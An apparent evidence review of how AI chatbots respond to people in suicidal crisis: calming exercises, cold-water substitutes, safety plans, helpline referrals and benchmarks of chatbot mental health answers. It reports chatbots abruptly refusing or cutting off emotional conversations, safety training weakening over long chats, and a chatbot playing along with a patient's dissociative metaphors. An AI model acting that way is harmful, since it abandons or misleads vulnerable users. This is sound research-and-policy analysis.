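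The survey had no control group, and respondents didn't rate how they had felt on arrival until after they had used the site. It also appeared only after visitors had spent at least a minute on the site on a phone, or several minutes on a computer, so it missed anyone who felt worse and left quickly. An earlier survey of the site found an average drop in suicidal thoughts of just 0.21 points on a five-point scale. *A Smartphone-Based Psychological Intervention for Nonsuicidal Self-Injury (Kalmer App)*, by Julià, Jaén and colleagues (2026), describes a planned randomised trial of an app for people who self-injure, which may provide better evidence.

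Suicidal thoughts are not a known medical reason to avoid slow breathing. But there is little evidence that a breathing exercise makes a suicidal person safer, so it is a poor choice for the main part of a chatbot's reply.

### The dispute over cold water and other substitutes

People with an urge to self-harm are sometimes advised to seek another strong but less dangerous sensation instead, such as cold. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), in instructions dated 1 September, forbids Claude to suggest substitutes that imitate self-harm or that use discomfort, pain or sensory shock, including cold water. The stated reason is that recreating the sensations or imagery of self-harm will "reinforce the pattern rather than interrupt it".

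Yet some DBT therapists teach people to use cold water. In the single-session trial by Ward-Ciesielski and colleagues, one of the five skills was "changing your body chemistry" by putting very cold water on the face, exercising hard, pacing the breath or relaxing the muscles. Cold water on the face can trigger a reflex that slows the heart, and is meant to reduce arousal, not cause pain.

Anthropic's argument makes most sense for someone who wants the cold because it hurts, since they would still be using pain to deal with distress. It is weaker for someone who uses cold water to calm a racing heart. A chatbot can't easily tell which reason a person has, and the same person might have both.

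Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Anthropic's instructions cite no study. The single-session trial did not test cold water separately, and the people who learned the DBT skills did no better than those who did the relaxation exercise. Full DBT's success doesn't show that cold water contributes to it. A proper test would randomly assign people who self-harm to use either cold or a gentler alternative when they feel an urge, and compare how often they harmed themselves over several months. Measuring relief after five minutes would not be enough, because Anthropic's concern is what people learn in the long run.

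One argument for substitutes is that brief discomfort is much better than an injury. This is a strong argument if the only alternative is self-harm, but a chatbot can usually suggest something else, such as going to sit with a friend. Cold water could also be dangerous for someone with a heart condition or an eating disorder because it can cause a sudden drop in heart rate. Anthropic's caution is therefore reasonable for a chatbot that knows nothing about the user's health, even though the company's claim about reinforcement is unproven.

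The ban covers what Claude suggests and includes no guidance on people whose therapist has already taught them to use cold water. If Claude told them that cold water would make their self-harm worse, it could undermine their treatment on the basis of an untested claim. It would be better for Claude to ask what the therapist advised and whether it has been helping.

### Safety planning

A safety plan is a short personal guide to getting through a suicidal crisis. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, it covers a person's warning signs, things that help them cope, people they can contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. The US National Institute of Mental Health's *Brief Suicide Prevention Interventions in Acute Care Settings* also mentions professionals or urgent care services to contact and places that can distract from suicidal thoughts.

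A safety plan also covers what to do if a coping exercise doesn't make someone feel better. One participant in the pilot by Whiteside and colleagues wrote that the skills helped early on, but that little worked once distress had passed a certain point. That person's plan might start with slow breathing, then visiting a neighbour, then phoning a sister. Making the home safer beforehand can protect them even if none of the other steps calms them down.

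NIMH describes a review in which brief interventions in acute care, such as emergency departments, seemed to reduce later suicide attempts. Some included safety planning, but others were phone calls, letters or help arranging appointments, so the overall result doesn't show how much a safety plan helps by itself. The outreach trial doesn't show this either. Its usual care already included safety plans for high-risk patients, as The Mental Elf notes, so all three groups could have had them.

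Who helps write the plan also matters. In *Collaboration matters*, Lohani et al. compared interventions with more or less clinician collaboration and noted that few researchers had studied this directly. Claude's crisis resources include a link to a digital plan from the nonprofit Koko, which takes about five minutes and needs no clinician. Anthropic calls safety planning "widely recommended" but cites no trial of this one. Evidence from hospitals may not apply to Koko's plan, just as evidence for full DBT doesn't apply to a few videos.

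Anthropic advises people to make a safety plan when they feel steadier, and says the plan does not replace crisis support. Someone in immediate danger needs another person or emergency services first, though they can fill in the plan while waiting for a helpline to answer.

Claude's instructions also forbid it to name methods of self-harm when discussing how to make a home safer, in case this triggers the user. This precaution is sensible but makes the step harder to explain. Claude can still ask whether anything nearby makes the person feel less safe, and whether someone they trust could help put it out of reach.

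A chatbot could begin by asking whether the person already has a safety plan. If they do and the first step hasn't worked, the chatbot can help them move on to the next step instead of offering another exercise. If they don't have a safety plan, it could ask what got them through the last time they felt like this and who could be with them tonight.

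## Referral to a crisis helpline

Most suicidal people who call the main US crisis line say that it helped them. But many people who see a helpline number never use it, and some have understandable reasons. A chatbot can address some of those reasons, though trial results are mixed on whether this gets more people to contact a helpline.

### From the number to the counsellor

A user may see a helpline number in the chatbot's reply or in a banner. Anthropic's banner can appear even when Claude's reply doesn't mention a helpline, and users can dismiss it for about two hours. The numbers come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries.

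Many people don't follow up on a referral to a helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) describes an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide helpline. About 3,800 people complete the test each month and 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Some may call later, but the researchers can't trace this because the service is anonymous.

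Those who do contact a helpline may have to wait. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, covers the 19.1 million calls, texts and chats that 988 received from July 2022 to September 2025. After callers choose a service from a menu, the system usually routes them to a nearby centre. If nobody there answers within two minutes, it sends the call to a national backup centre. The share of calls answered rose from about 83% to 90%, and the average wait each month was between 31 and 39 seconds.

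Waits were less predictable for texts, averaging from 44 seconds in the best month to more than 12 minutes in the worst. When a chatbot suggests texting to someone who dreads the phone, it should mention that a reply may take several minutes, because the person may otherwise take the silence as a rejection. Answer rates for calls also varied by state, from 57% to 100% in September 2025.

When a caller gets through, the counsellor listens, asks about suicidal thoughts and may help the caller plan how to stay safe. The counsellor can also suggest local services, or call an ambulance or the police if the caller seems to be in immediate danger. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 44% of callers whom counsellors had referred to mental health care went on to use it.

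### What callers say afterwards

Gould, Lake and colleagues (*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, 2025) interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called the Lifeline in 2020 or 2021, before it adopted the number 988. Just over half had attempted suicide at some point, and a similar share said they had been at least somewhat likely to act on their suicidal thoughts. The interviews took place an average of about two weeks after the call.

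About 72% said the call had helped a lot and 26% said it had helped a little. Only three people said it had made things worse. When the interviewers asked whether the call had stopped them from killing themselves, 88% said it had, at least a little, but 41% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

These answers are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group. Many suicidal crises pass within hours, so some callers would have felt better anyway, and nobody can be sure what they would have done without the call. Counsellors also didn't invite callers into the study if they needed emergency services, so it leaves out the people in most danger, as well as anyone who called for support and had police sent to their home.

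People who disliked the call may also have been less willing to take part. About 77% of the callers counsellors approached agreed to be contacted, and about 70% of the eligible people researchers then tried to interview completed the interview, so the results cover roughly 54% of those approached. Even if the call had helped none of the others, it would still have helped just over half of those approached. Missing interviews therefore can't account for the whole result, although the lack of a comparison group still could.

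Callers who felt that the counsellor had listened and worked with them were more likely to say that the call had helped a lot, and less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since. Being referred to mental health services made no detectable difference to any outcome. This doesn't prove that listening caused the improvement, but it is a reason for a chatbot not to treat referral as the main help it can offer.

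Results for online chat look weaker than those for phone calls. Gould and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Lifeline's chat service in which two-thirds of suicidal users found it helpful and nearly half felt less suicidal by the end. That study used automated surveys instead of interviews, and people may criticise a service more readily on a form than to an interviewer. But someone already typing to a chatbot may well choose chat over a phone call, so the 98% who said a call had helped them may overstate how often a referral would help.

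### How good the wider evidence is

Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and 2018 and judged 80% to be at high risk of bias. Many of the studies left out the callers at highest risk, and about half measured only what happened during the call. Spahn and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of crisis lines and other easily accessible services and found that crisis lines consistently reduced distress and suicidal thoughts, though this evidence was also mainly short-term.

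Quality also varies from call to call. In one study that Hoffberg and colleagues describe, researchers listened silently to 1,431 US crisis calls in 2003 and 2004. The people answering did not ask about suicidal thoughts in half of the calls and fell below minimum standards in about 16%. In four calls they told the caller to go ahead and kill himself.

That was more than twenty years ago, and training has probably improved. In a 2014 study of Californian hotlines, counsellors at centres in the national Lifeline network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. But the older study shows that a user who reports a terrible call may be describing it accurately.

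Hoffberg and colleagues found only two randomised trials. The better one compared counsellors who had taken a course in suicide intervention with counsellors who hadn't. Across 1,507 calls, callers whose counsellor had taken the course had 74% higher odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call. This is good evidence for the course, but everyone in the trial spoke to a counsellor, so it doesn't show how much better a call is than no call.

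A trial of whether helplines prevent suicide would be very hard to run. Researchers can't ethically refuse to connect half of the suicidal people who call, and callers to anonymous services are hard to find later. The trial would also have to be large, because suicide is rare even among people at high risk. Suppose that 0.5% of callers would die by suicide within a year without a helpline, and that a call lowers this to 0.4%. By a common approximation, each group would need 16 × 0.0045 × 0.9955 ÷ 0.001², or about 72,000 people.

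Researchers could leave the helpline open to everyone and randomly encourage some people to use it. But if encouragement raised use by only 9 percentage points, the difference between the groups would be about a tenth of the benefit of a call, so the trial would need more than 100 times as many people. This design could work for distress the next day, which is common and easy to measure, but is impractical for deaths.

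### Youth suicides after the launch of 988

A study from April 2026 used national death records to estimate how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide after July 2022 if 988 had not launched. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 actual deaths, 11% fewer than the 39,901 expected. Scientific American reports that the data ran through 2024.

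If youth suicides were about to fall anyway, the model that produced the expected number would have predicted too many deaths, and the comparison would overstate 988's effect. The US suicide rate was falling overall, and Newsday notes that the researchers can't be certain that 988 was the only cause.

They checked this with several comparisons. Deaths fell further below expectations among young people than among people over 65, who use the line less. Deaths in England showed no similar change. England had no launch like that of 988, but the Samaritans already ran a helpline there, so it is odd that Newsday describes England as having no comparable lifeline.

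Comparing states is more informative. In the states where answered calls rose most, suicides among young people were 18.2% below the expected number, compared with 10.6% below in states with low uptake. This 7.6-point difference is consistent with a benefit from extra calls, although states that promoted 988 heavily may also have spent more on other mental health care. The large drop in low-uptake states suggests that something besides extra calls was reducing deaths across the country.

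The launch of 988 provides the best evidence so far that a national helpline saves lives. It is weaker evidence that referrals by chatbots do, because the launch brought advertising, new funding and more counsellors, whereas a chatbot only gives the number to one more person.

### Testing the referral message

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether people are more likely to use crisis services if an app responds to their reasons for avoiding them. The trial ran in 2017 on Koko, an app where users posted about their problems and supported one another. Morris co-founded Koko, which now provides the safety-plan tool that Anthropic links to.

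Software and human moderators identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis, and all of them saw a list of crisis services. The 805 people in the control group then went on using the app. The app asked the other 775 how likely they were to try the services, and only 22% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of possible reasons for not using them. Among those who later answered a follow-up survey, these were the most common choices:

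| Reason for not using a crisis service | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| I just want to chat | 53.1% |
| I don't want police called | 42.5% |
| My thoughts are too intense | 30.7% |
| I don't trust professionals | 19.7% |
| I don't have a phone | 13.7% |

When users chose a reason, the app showed them a short message about it. Those who feared the police, for example, read that emergency rescues were extremely rare, happening in less than 1% of cases. The app showed this figure in 2017, and the rate may be different now.

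At the follow-up, typically about 11 hours later, 48.9% of the intervention group said they had tried a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group. Only 41% of participants replied. If none of the others tried a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, which still means one extra user for every 23 people who received the intervention. More people had used a text line than a phone hotline, which makes sense if many just wanted to chat.

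It isn't clear what users meant when they said they had "tried" a service. Those who had told the app they weren't in crisis reported trying one about as often as everyone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some had been hiding their distress. Others may have tapped a link out of curiosity and counted that as trying the service.

The effect may also have come from a question rather than from the messages. Only the intervention group had to say how likely they were to use the services, and answering may have prompted some people to act. Which reasons people explored, and how many, made no detectable difference.

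Van der Burgt and colleagues ran a similar trial on the Dutch helpline's website. They recruited people with severe suicidal thoughts who said they were unlikely to contact the helpline, and asked them why. Half then received a general recommendation to get in touch. The others received a message tailored to their reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone could choose between buttons marked "exit" and "helpline".

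The tailored message did not increase use of the helpline button. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read it chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who read the general advice. Those who read the tailored message said they were slightly more likely to contact the helpline later, but a stated intention is weaker evidence than a click.

Both trials could be right if asking about a person's reasons matters more than the message that follows, since both Dutch groups answered that question. Plain facts about the police may also work better than quotations, or the Koko result may partly reflect who answered the survey. About a third of the reluctant people in each Dutch group chose the helpline, which suggests that an obvious button at the right moment may do as much as careful persuasion. But 37% of those in the Dutch trial left before finishing, so the true share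 is probably lower.

The Koko figures also suggest that most people who see a helpline number drop out before trying it. If 16 of every 100 try it and counsellors answer 90% of contacts, about 14 get through. Answering every contact would let fewer than two more people get through, while raising the number who try from 16 to 20 would let between three and four more get through.

A chatbot could apply this by giving the number and then asking, "Is there anything that would make it hard to contact them?" The person may say they have no privacy at home or have already called.

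### When a referral misfires

A man writes that his dog has died and he can't stop crying, and a chatbot refers him to the 988 helpline. He isn't suicidal, but 988 also takes people in emotional distress, so the referral isn't wrong. The problem is that the reply contains little else. He wanted to talk about his dog, and he may conclude that his grief is abnormal or too much for the chatbot to discuss.

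People in real danger may instead assume that a helpline isn't meant for them. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason for avoiding the helpline was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", which 27% of participants chose even though all of them had severe suicidal thoughts. The phrase "if you're in crisis" may lead such people to decide they don't qualify. A chatbot could write that people also call when they're lonely or have had an awful day. The Dutch results give little reason to expect many more calls from this wording, but it describes more accurately why people call.

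Unwanted intrusive thoughts are harder to handle. Suppose a new mother writes that she keeps picturing herself dropping her baby down the stairs, and that the image horrifies her. If she has OCD, a crisis number may seem to confirm that she is dangerous and may leave her too frightened to tell a doctor about the thought. The chatbot should ask whether she wants to do it or is afraid that she might, and whether she feels able to keep herself and the baby safe. One reassuring answer can't rule out danger, but asking is better than assuming she intends to act on the thought.

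Fear of police involvement, cost or being put in hospital can deter people from calling a helpline. NAMI/Ipsos' *Summer 2026 988 & Policy Priorities* (2026), a US poll for the National Alliance on Mental Illness, found that over half of Americans saw cost and police involvement as possible deterrents. LGBTQ+ people were more likely to worry about a police response (69% compared with 49%). Jaroszewski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines said fear of being put in hospital was a barrier to getting help.

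Concerns about cost are easy to address because the call is free, although an ambulance or a hospital stay may not be. Concerns about the police are more delicate. Anthropic instructs Claude not to make categorical claims about confidentiality or the involvement of authorities, because such claims are inaccurate and what happens depends on the circumstances. If someone calls after being promised that nobody will send the police, and officers then arrive, that person may never ask for help again.

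But avoiding the subject would not address the fear. Claude could write, "Most helplines keep calls private, but they may contact emergency services if they think someone's life is in immediate danger. You can ask about their policy at the start." Anthropic's public help page gives much the same explanation. Some users may also worry that the chatbot company will report them. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

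If a user has had a bad experience with a helpline, Claude's instructions are to acknowledge what happened without dwelling on the details or agreeing that all future help will go the same way. Claude should also keep offering resources, which is sensible as long as it doesn't repeat the same number. If a woman says that a counsellor rushed her off the phone, Claude could suggest a text service, another helpline or a friend, and ask what she had hoped the counsellor would do.

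Finally, the number may be out of date. When Jaroszewski and colleagues ran their trial in 2017, Koko referred Americans with eating disorders to NEDA, the charity that later promoted Tessa and closed its helpline. Claude's instructions now state that NEDA's helpline is permanently disconnected and direct users to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead. Without such a correction, a model trained on old web pages could easily keep recommending NEDA.

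Services within a working helpline can also disappear. From September 2022 to July 2025, 988 had a separate option for LGBTQ+ young people. It received nearly 70,000 contacts in June 2025, its last full month. Congress has since restored the funding, but GAO reports that officials were still working on the requirements in March 2026. A chatbot that gave a gay teenager the correct number during that gap would still have been wrong to promise a specialist counsellor.

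Location causes similar errors. The US number does not help a student in Britain, and a traveller's phone settings may indicate the wrong country. Even within the US, 988 was still routing texts by area code in March 2026, so a New Yorker with a Texas number could reach a counsellor who knew little about services in New York. Asking "Which country are you in?" takes only a few seconds, and looking up the number when it is needed is safer than relying on a model's memory.

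### Using a referral to end the conversation

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) argue that a chatbot can cause harm by suddenly cutting off an emotional conversation for safety reasons. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". Their main example is a post on the social network RedNote by someone who had felt complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation. They report that the interruption left the person distressed and isolated.

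Ni and Yang also quote users from an earlier study, who called such refusals "arbitrary" and "unsettling" and described having to "fight with AI to get empathy". These accounts show that some people feel rejected, but not how often this happens or whether it makes anyone more likely to harm themselves. Ni and Yang acknowledge that their paper is conceptual and that researchers still need to test the idea.

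The Koko trial gives their argument some indirect support, since the most common reason for not using a crisis service was "I just want to chat". A chatbot that gives these users a helpline number and stops responding ends the chat they wanted and sends them to a service they have already said they don't want.

Ending some conversations may also be justified. A user who keeps chatting may put off calling someone who could come over. Long conversations may also be less safe. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of ChatGPT's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. The model might suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A company that can't prevent this has a reason to limit how long conversations run.

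Ni and Yang propose a gradual handover instead. The chatbot would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain in plain language that its safety rules limit what it can discuss, and offer a few options, such as drafting a message to a friend, planning a call to a helpline or doing a grounding exercise. It would then help with whichever the person chose. Nobody has tested the procedure, and it has too many stages for someone who has already taken an overdose and needs an ambulance. It could also end up replacing a scripted referral with a scripted grounding exercise.

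The most useful part of a referral is helping with the call itself. If someone doesn't know how to begin, the chatbot can suggest an opening sentence, such as "I've been thinking about suicide and I'm nervous about talking." It can stay available while the person waits for an answer, then encourage them to give the counsellor their full attention.

### Repeating the number

A user who has ignored a helpline number twice is unlikely to respond to a third mention unless something has changed. Claude's banner can reappear after about two hours, which is reasonable if the user's mood has worsened since the first one. But if a chatbot ends every reply in a single conversation with the same number, the user may learn to skip the last paragraph.

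Repeated referrals can also falsely reassure a company that its safeguard is working. Its records may show that the chatbot recommended a helpline dozens of times, but not whether the person called, got through or found it useful. If the person is still describing plans to die after dozens of recommendations, that suggests the referral has failed.

After the first referral, the chatbot should ask what happened. If the person didn't call, it can ask what stopped them. If they called and the call didn't help, the chatbot can suggest someone else to contact. If they are about to act, it should stop discussing their reasons and urge them to contact emergency services or get to another person now. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring one-click contact with emergency services and people the user trusts, which would make it easier to reach help when doing so is hardest.

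An alternative to a helpline has to be better than the helpline, and a peer forum may not be, even for people who just want to chat. Spahn and colleagues describe a survey of 106 users of a moderated Dutch forum. After a visit, 35% felt better, 53% felt no different and 12% felt worse. About 12% of the users had visited to look for suicide methods.

### The case for over-referral

On its help page, Anthropic says it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone who could use it. The argument is strong because missing someone can do far more harm than showing an unnecessary banner. Suppose 10,000 people see a crisis banner and 9,900 of them don't need it. If each of them spends five seconds dismissing it, together they lose about 14 hours. If one of the other 100 calls and survives because of the banner, it was clearly worth showing.

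A chatbot also can't rely on people to say they need help. Some people hide suicidal thoughts, and others bring them up through a story or a question about a friend. A visible helpline number lets these people get help without admitting anything to the chatbot.

The calculation assumes that an unnecessary referral only takes up a few seconds, but it could do real harm to the mother with intrusive thoughts. Users may also learn that certain words bring up a crisis message and stop using them, which would make later danger harder to notice. In the large outreach trial, patients offered an online skills course harmed themselves more often, so even a well-meant offer of limited help may discourage some people. Nobody has measured how often helpline numbers have any of these effects.

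These harms depend heavily on what comes with the helpline number. The user loses the conversation if the number replaces a reply, but loses nothing if it appears in a banner beside a full and attentive one. The argument for over-referral therefore justifies showing the number freely, but not refusing to talk.

Claude's instructions include a lighter form of referral for people who ask factual questions about suicide. Claude answers, then notes that the subject is sensitive and offers to help find support if the person is struggling, but it doesn't list specific services unless they ask. The offer adds one sentence to the answer a student gets for an essay, and it gives someone who was asking about themselves an easy way to say so.

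## What chatbots recommend in tests and in use

Researchers have collected tens of thousands of chatbot answers to mental health questions but have hardly looked at breathing and grounding exercises. Their tests show how much an answer depends on the wording of the question, and how often clinicians disagree about what a good answer is.

### One case, three people asking

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues wrote 19 short case descriptions for *Curbside Chatbots* (2026). Seventeen covered conditions such as panic disorder, OCD, PTSD and first-episode schizophrenia, and the other two covered ordinary stress and recent grief. Each case had three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative and the person affected. In the panic disorder case, the person affected describes attacks several times a week, with "heart racing, cant breathe, feel like im dying".

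Every version ended with one of five questions. One was open ("What would you recommend for me?"). The other four asked whether the model would recommend any medication, any therapy, any procedure (such as brain stimulation) or any app. The researchers put each combination to 41 models three times, which gave 19 × 3 × 5 × 41 × 3 = 35,055 answers.

The researchers had 29 of the models rate long lists of treatments for the same cases, from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (an excellent first choice). They used these ratings rather than deciding in advance which answers were right, because experts often disagree. The models mostly recommended what they rated well. In 621 instances, at least 5% of the answers about a case recommended a particular treatment, and in 537 of these the treatment's average rating was above zero. But this only tests whether the models' recommendations match their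 ratings. A model that wrongly considered body scans ideal for everyone would recommend them and rate them highly, so the test would not reveal the mistake.

Models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. Some difference makes sense, since a clinician is already a professional. But the clinician's version of the question named the diagnosis for all 17 conditions, while the patient's version named it for seven and the relative's for six, so the missing diagnoses may explain part of the gap.

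The 95% figure is probably too high. A language model did the counting. In a sample that people also checked, the model found this advice in 85% of answers, while the human coders found it in 74%. The human coders agreed with one another on only 77% of the answers.

By the same count, 64% of answers about ordinary stress advised seeing a professional. The person described had started a demanding job two weeks earlier, was sleeping and eating well, and was already settling in. Many of these answers may have suggested seeing someone only if the stress didn't pass, which is reasonable. But when most answers include this advice, even for someone who is fine, it is close to automatic.

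### Headspace for ordinary stress

When asked an open-ended question about the stressed person, models generally recommended little, averaging 1.6 treatments or resources compared with 11.8 across all the cases. When they rated lists of options, they rated doing nothing highest, or tied for highest, 93% of the time.

Chatbots mentioned Headspace, a meditation app that also has breathing exercises, in 84% of answers to the question about apps but only 6.5% of answers to the open question. For someone whose spouse had died three weeks earlier, they mentioned Calm, a similar app, in 84% of answers to the question about apps and 1.1% of answers to the open one.

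The models seldom answered no, although the question allowed it. These figures don't show that their advice was harmful. A person who asks about apps presumably wants one, and a few minutes of meditation is unlikely to hurt someone who is nervous about a new job. The models also gave Headspace an average rating of +2.2 for that case, so they were not recommending something they rated badly.

Flathers and colleagues found that models named Headspace and Calm in all 19 cases when asked about apps. One of the two ranked first in seven cases, mostly those where no more specific app existed. The models seem to name these apps by default, even for first-episode schizophrenia and PTSD, for which a general meditation app is a less obvious choice.

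Someone who writes "How do I calm down?" is asking for a particular kind of help, so the chatbot may offer a technique even if it would have answered "What should I do?" by asking what was wrong. The researchers had planned another question, about changes people could make by themselves, which might have prompted suggestions of breathing and grounding exercises, but they did not use it.

### Why breathing exercises are missing from the count

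The language model that did the counting was told to include anything a person could seek outside the conversation and to skip coping techniques taught in the answer itself. The guide for the human coders gives breathing exercises as an example of what to leave out. An answer to the patient with panic attacks could therefore have started by suggesting ten slow breaths without affecting any of the results.

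The study covers some treatments similar to these exercises. Its list of therapies to rate includes mindfulness-based stress reduction and applied relaxation, which teaches people to relax quickly at the first signs of anxiety. Its list of digital tools includes Breathwrk, a breathing app, and Freespira, a commercial version of the carbon dioxide training for panic disorder. The study counted a helpline as a recommendation if an answer told the person to contact one. But none of the lists to rate included a helpline, so the study doesn't show when the models would rate one as a good choice.

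This gap would be fairly easy to fill. The team plans to release all 35,055 answers and has already searched them for drug brands and the names of regulators. A search for "slow breaths" or "5-4-3-2-1" would give a rough estimate of how often chatbots recommended an exercise in each case. Someone would still have to read a sample, because a keyword search can't distinguish a recommendation from a warning.

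A more serious limit is that the cases are simpler than real conversations. Each model saw a single message, with no earlier conversation and none of the standing instructions that companies give their chatbots. The patient with schizophrenia has been out of hospital for a few weeks and feels "pretty normal now". Nobody in the 19 cases describes a delusion while having it, as the user who feared the aircraft did.

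Flathers and colleagues illustrate the problem with lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant approved in the US for binge-eating disorder. The models readily recommended it for that condition but rated it below zero for anorexia, bulimia and bipolar disorder, in which it can be dangerous. That is good advice only if the person's condition is known, and someone who writes that they can't control their eating could have any of several conditions.

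The same is true of calming exercises. A model might have learned that a body scan is a poor choice for someone who feels detached from their body, but this helps only if it recognises detachment in a rambling message about work, sleep and an argument with a sister. The study did not test whether models can do this.

### Simulated patients who reveal risk gradually

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real conversation by having GPT-4o play 200 patients, each of whom talked with the chatbot for up to 20 turns. Of these patients, 160 were dealing with suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or a combination of these, and revealed this gradually. The study tested 33 models in 125 configurations, which varied in their instructions and in the amount of reasoning before each reply. GPT-4o then scored the conversations against criteria that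 clinicians had helped to write.

The models were much better at recognising risk than at asking about it. Across all configurations, scores averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring risk, where the worst configuration scored 22.1. Weaker models left out essential questions and sometimes missed the danger. Many low-ranked models still scored highly for supportive conversation.

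A chatbot that relies on scripts could notice that someone is suicidal, reply kindly and give a helpline number without finding out whether they have a plan or whether anyone is with them. A benchmark that scored only recognition and kindness would not distinguish it from a chatbot that asked those questions.

Instructing models to behave more like a supportive listener, with warmth, reflective listening and short, focused questions, did not reliably improve how they handled risk. In 61 matched comparisons, the instructions improved the handling of risk in 24 and worsened it in 37, with an average gain of only 0.11 points. Some weak models improved a lot, including one that gained 17.9 points. More reasoning before each reply worsened results in 21 of 30 comparisons.

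The benchmark can't show whether chatbots suggest unsuitable exercises. Its risk areas do not include psychosis, panic, OCD or dissociation. Vowels and colleagues describe criteria for accurate psychological knowledge and for sensitivity to the person's circumstances, but keep the exact wording private so that companies can't train models to pass. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a chatbot would lose marks for suggesting slow breathing to a woman whose violent partner is outside the door.

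The evidence that the simulated patients are realistic also has a gap. The team found considerable overlap between the simulated patients' language and 50 real conversations between people and a chatbot called Amanda. But the studies that supplied those conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so the team compared only simulated patients with no risk. Real suicidal people may be vaguer or more guarded, or may log off after three messages.

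### Simulated patients with alcohol problems

Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, also simulated what happened to patients between conversations. They had a model play 15 people with alcohol use disorder and keep track of feelings such as hopelessness after every message. The patients had up to four weekly sessions with one of four chatbots:

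- ChatGPT with almost no special instructions
- a popular "Psychologist" character on the platform Character.AI
- ChatGPT with instructions to use motivational interviewing, in which a therapist helps people find their own reasons to change
- Gemini with the same instructions

For comparison, some simulated patients read a US government booklet about drinking, and others talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to be cruel. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because simulated patients dropped out or died by suicide.

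In the most striking failure, chatbots went along with a patient's dark metaphors until the patient seemed to lose touch with reality. One patient compared life to being trapped in a flooded mine, and the Character.AI chatbot advised moving along the walls. When the patient replied that their fingers were broken and the wall was gone, the chatbot told them to try to feel something else. The patient finally said there was no longer a "me" to do the feeling.

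The chatbot's responses resembled sensory grounding, but they kept directing the patient's attention to the feel of imaginary rock instead of the chair they were sitting on. A familiar technique can go wrong in this way when a chatbot fails to distinguish what is real in the conversation from what is imagined.

Steenstra and colleagues also scored how the chatbots handled emergencies, including acute psychosis and severe dissociation. Under their plan, the chatbot should ask whether the person feels safe, find out whether anyone nearby can help, recommend emergency care and alert a human supervisor if there is one. None of their examples of a good response is a breathing or grounding exercise. The two chatbots with special instructions were better at asking about danger, as their instructions told them to do, but no better at calming the situation down.

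The totals for bad outcomes, such as relapse or self-harm, are harder to believe. ChatGPT had 217 with almost no instructions and 362 with instructions, while the booklet had 489, the most of the five (excluding the cruel chatbot). Four of the 30 simulated courses with the booklet (13%) ended in suicide within about a month, a rate far too high to be plausible for people who have read a booklet about drinking.

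The simulation evidently produces far too many disasters, so its counts can't be used to measure how dangerous a real chatbot is. Nine clinicians and students rated the simulated patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and one complained that a patient sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie". The transcripts are more useful than the counts because the chatbots did write those replies, even if no real patient received them.

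### Questions and exercises in simulated therapy

*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) sorts what therapists do into ten "moves", such as asking a question or offering an interpretation. Exercises have their own category, teaching a skill, and the paper's example is a slow breathing cycle. The researchers, most of whom work for the digital health company Sword Health, compared three models with human therapists, mostly practising CBT or something close to it.

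The models asked far more questions than the therapists did and neglected several common CBT techniques. This is compatible with the finding by Vowels and colleagues that models ask too little about risk, because a chatbot can repeatedly ask how something made the user feel without ever asking whether there are pills in the house.

The results don't show that everyday chatbots are too reluctant to suggest exercises. Baldo and colleagues instructed the models to act as clinicians, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT in the middle of a panic attack gets a general assistant. They also set out to describe what the models did without judging it, so a breathing exercise that suited the patient and one that frightened the patient would count the same. Researchers could apply their method to conversations with general-purpose chatbots to measure how many questions a chatbot asks before it suggests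 its first exercise.

### What OpenAI's scores measure

OpenAI's October 2025 document reports that, in a set of difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 model responded as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the 27% figure does not measure how well the previous version responded to distressed users in general.

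"Compliance" here means that an automated grader judged a reply to match OpenAI's own rules. Some of those rules are clearly worth following, such as not affirming delusions, and a model that follows them much more often is probably safer. But the score doesn't measure whether the rules themselves are good. OpenAI published the reply about the aircraft as an example of what it wanted, so that reply presumably complies, even though it makes seeing a doctor sound optional. A model could therefore score 100% and still send a similar grounding list to everyone with a delusion.

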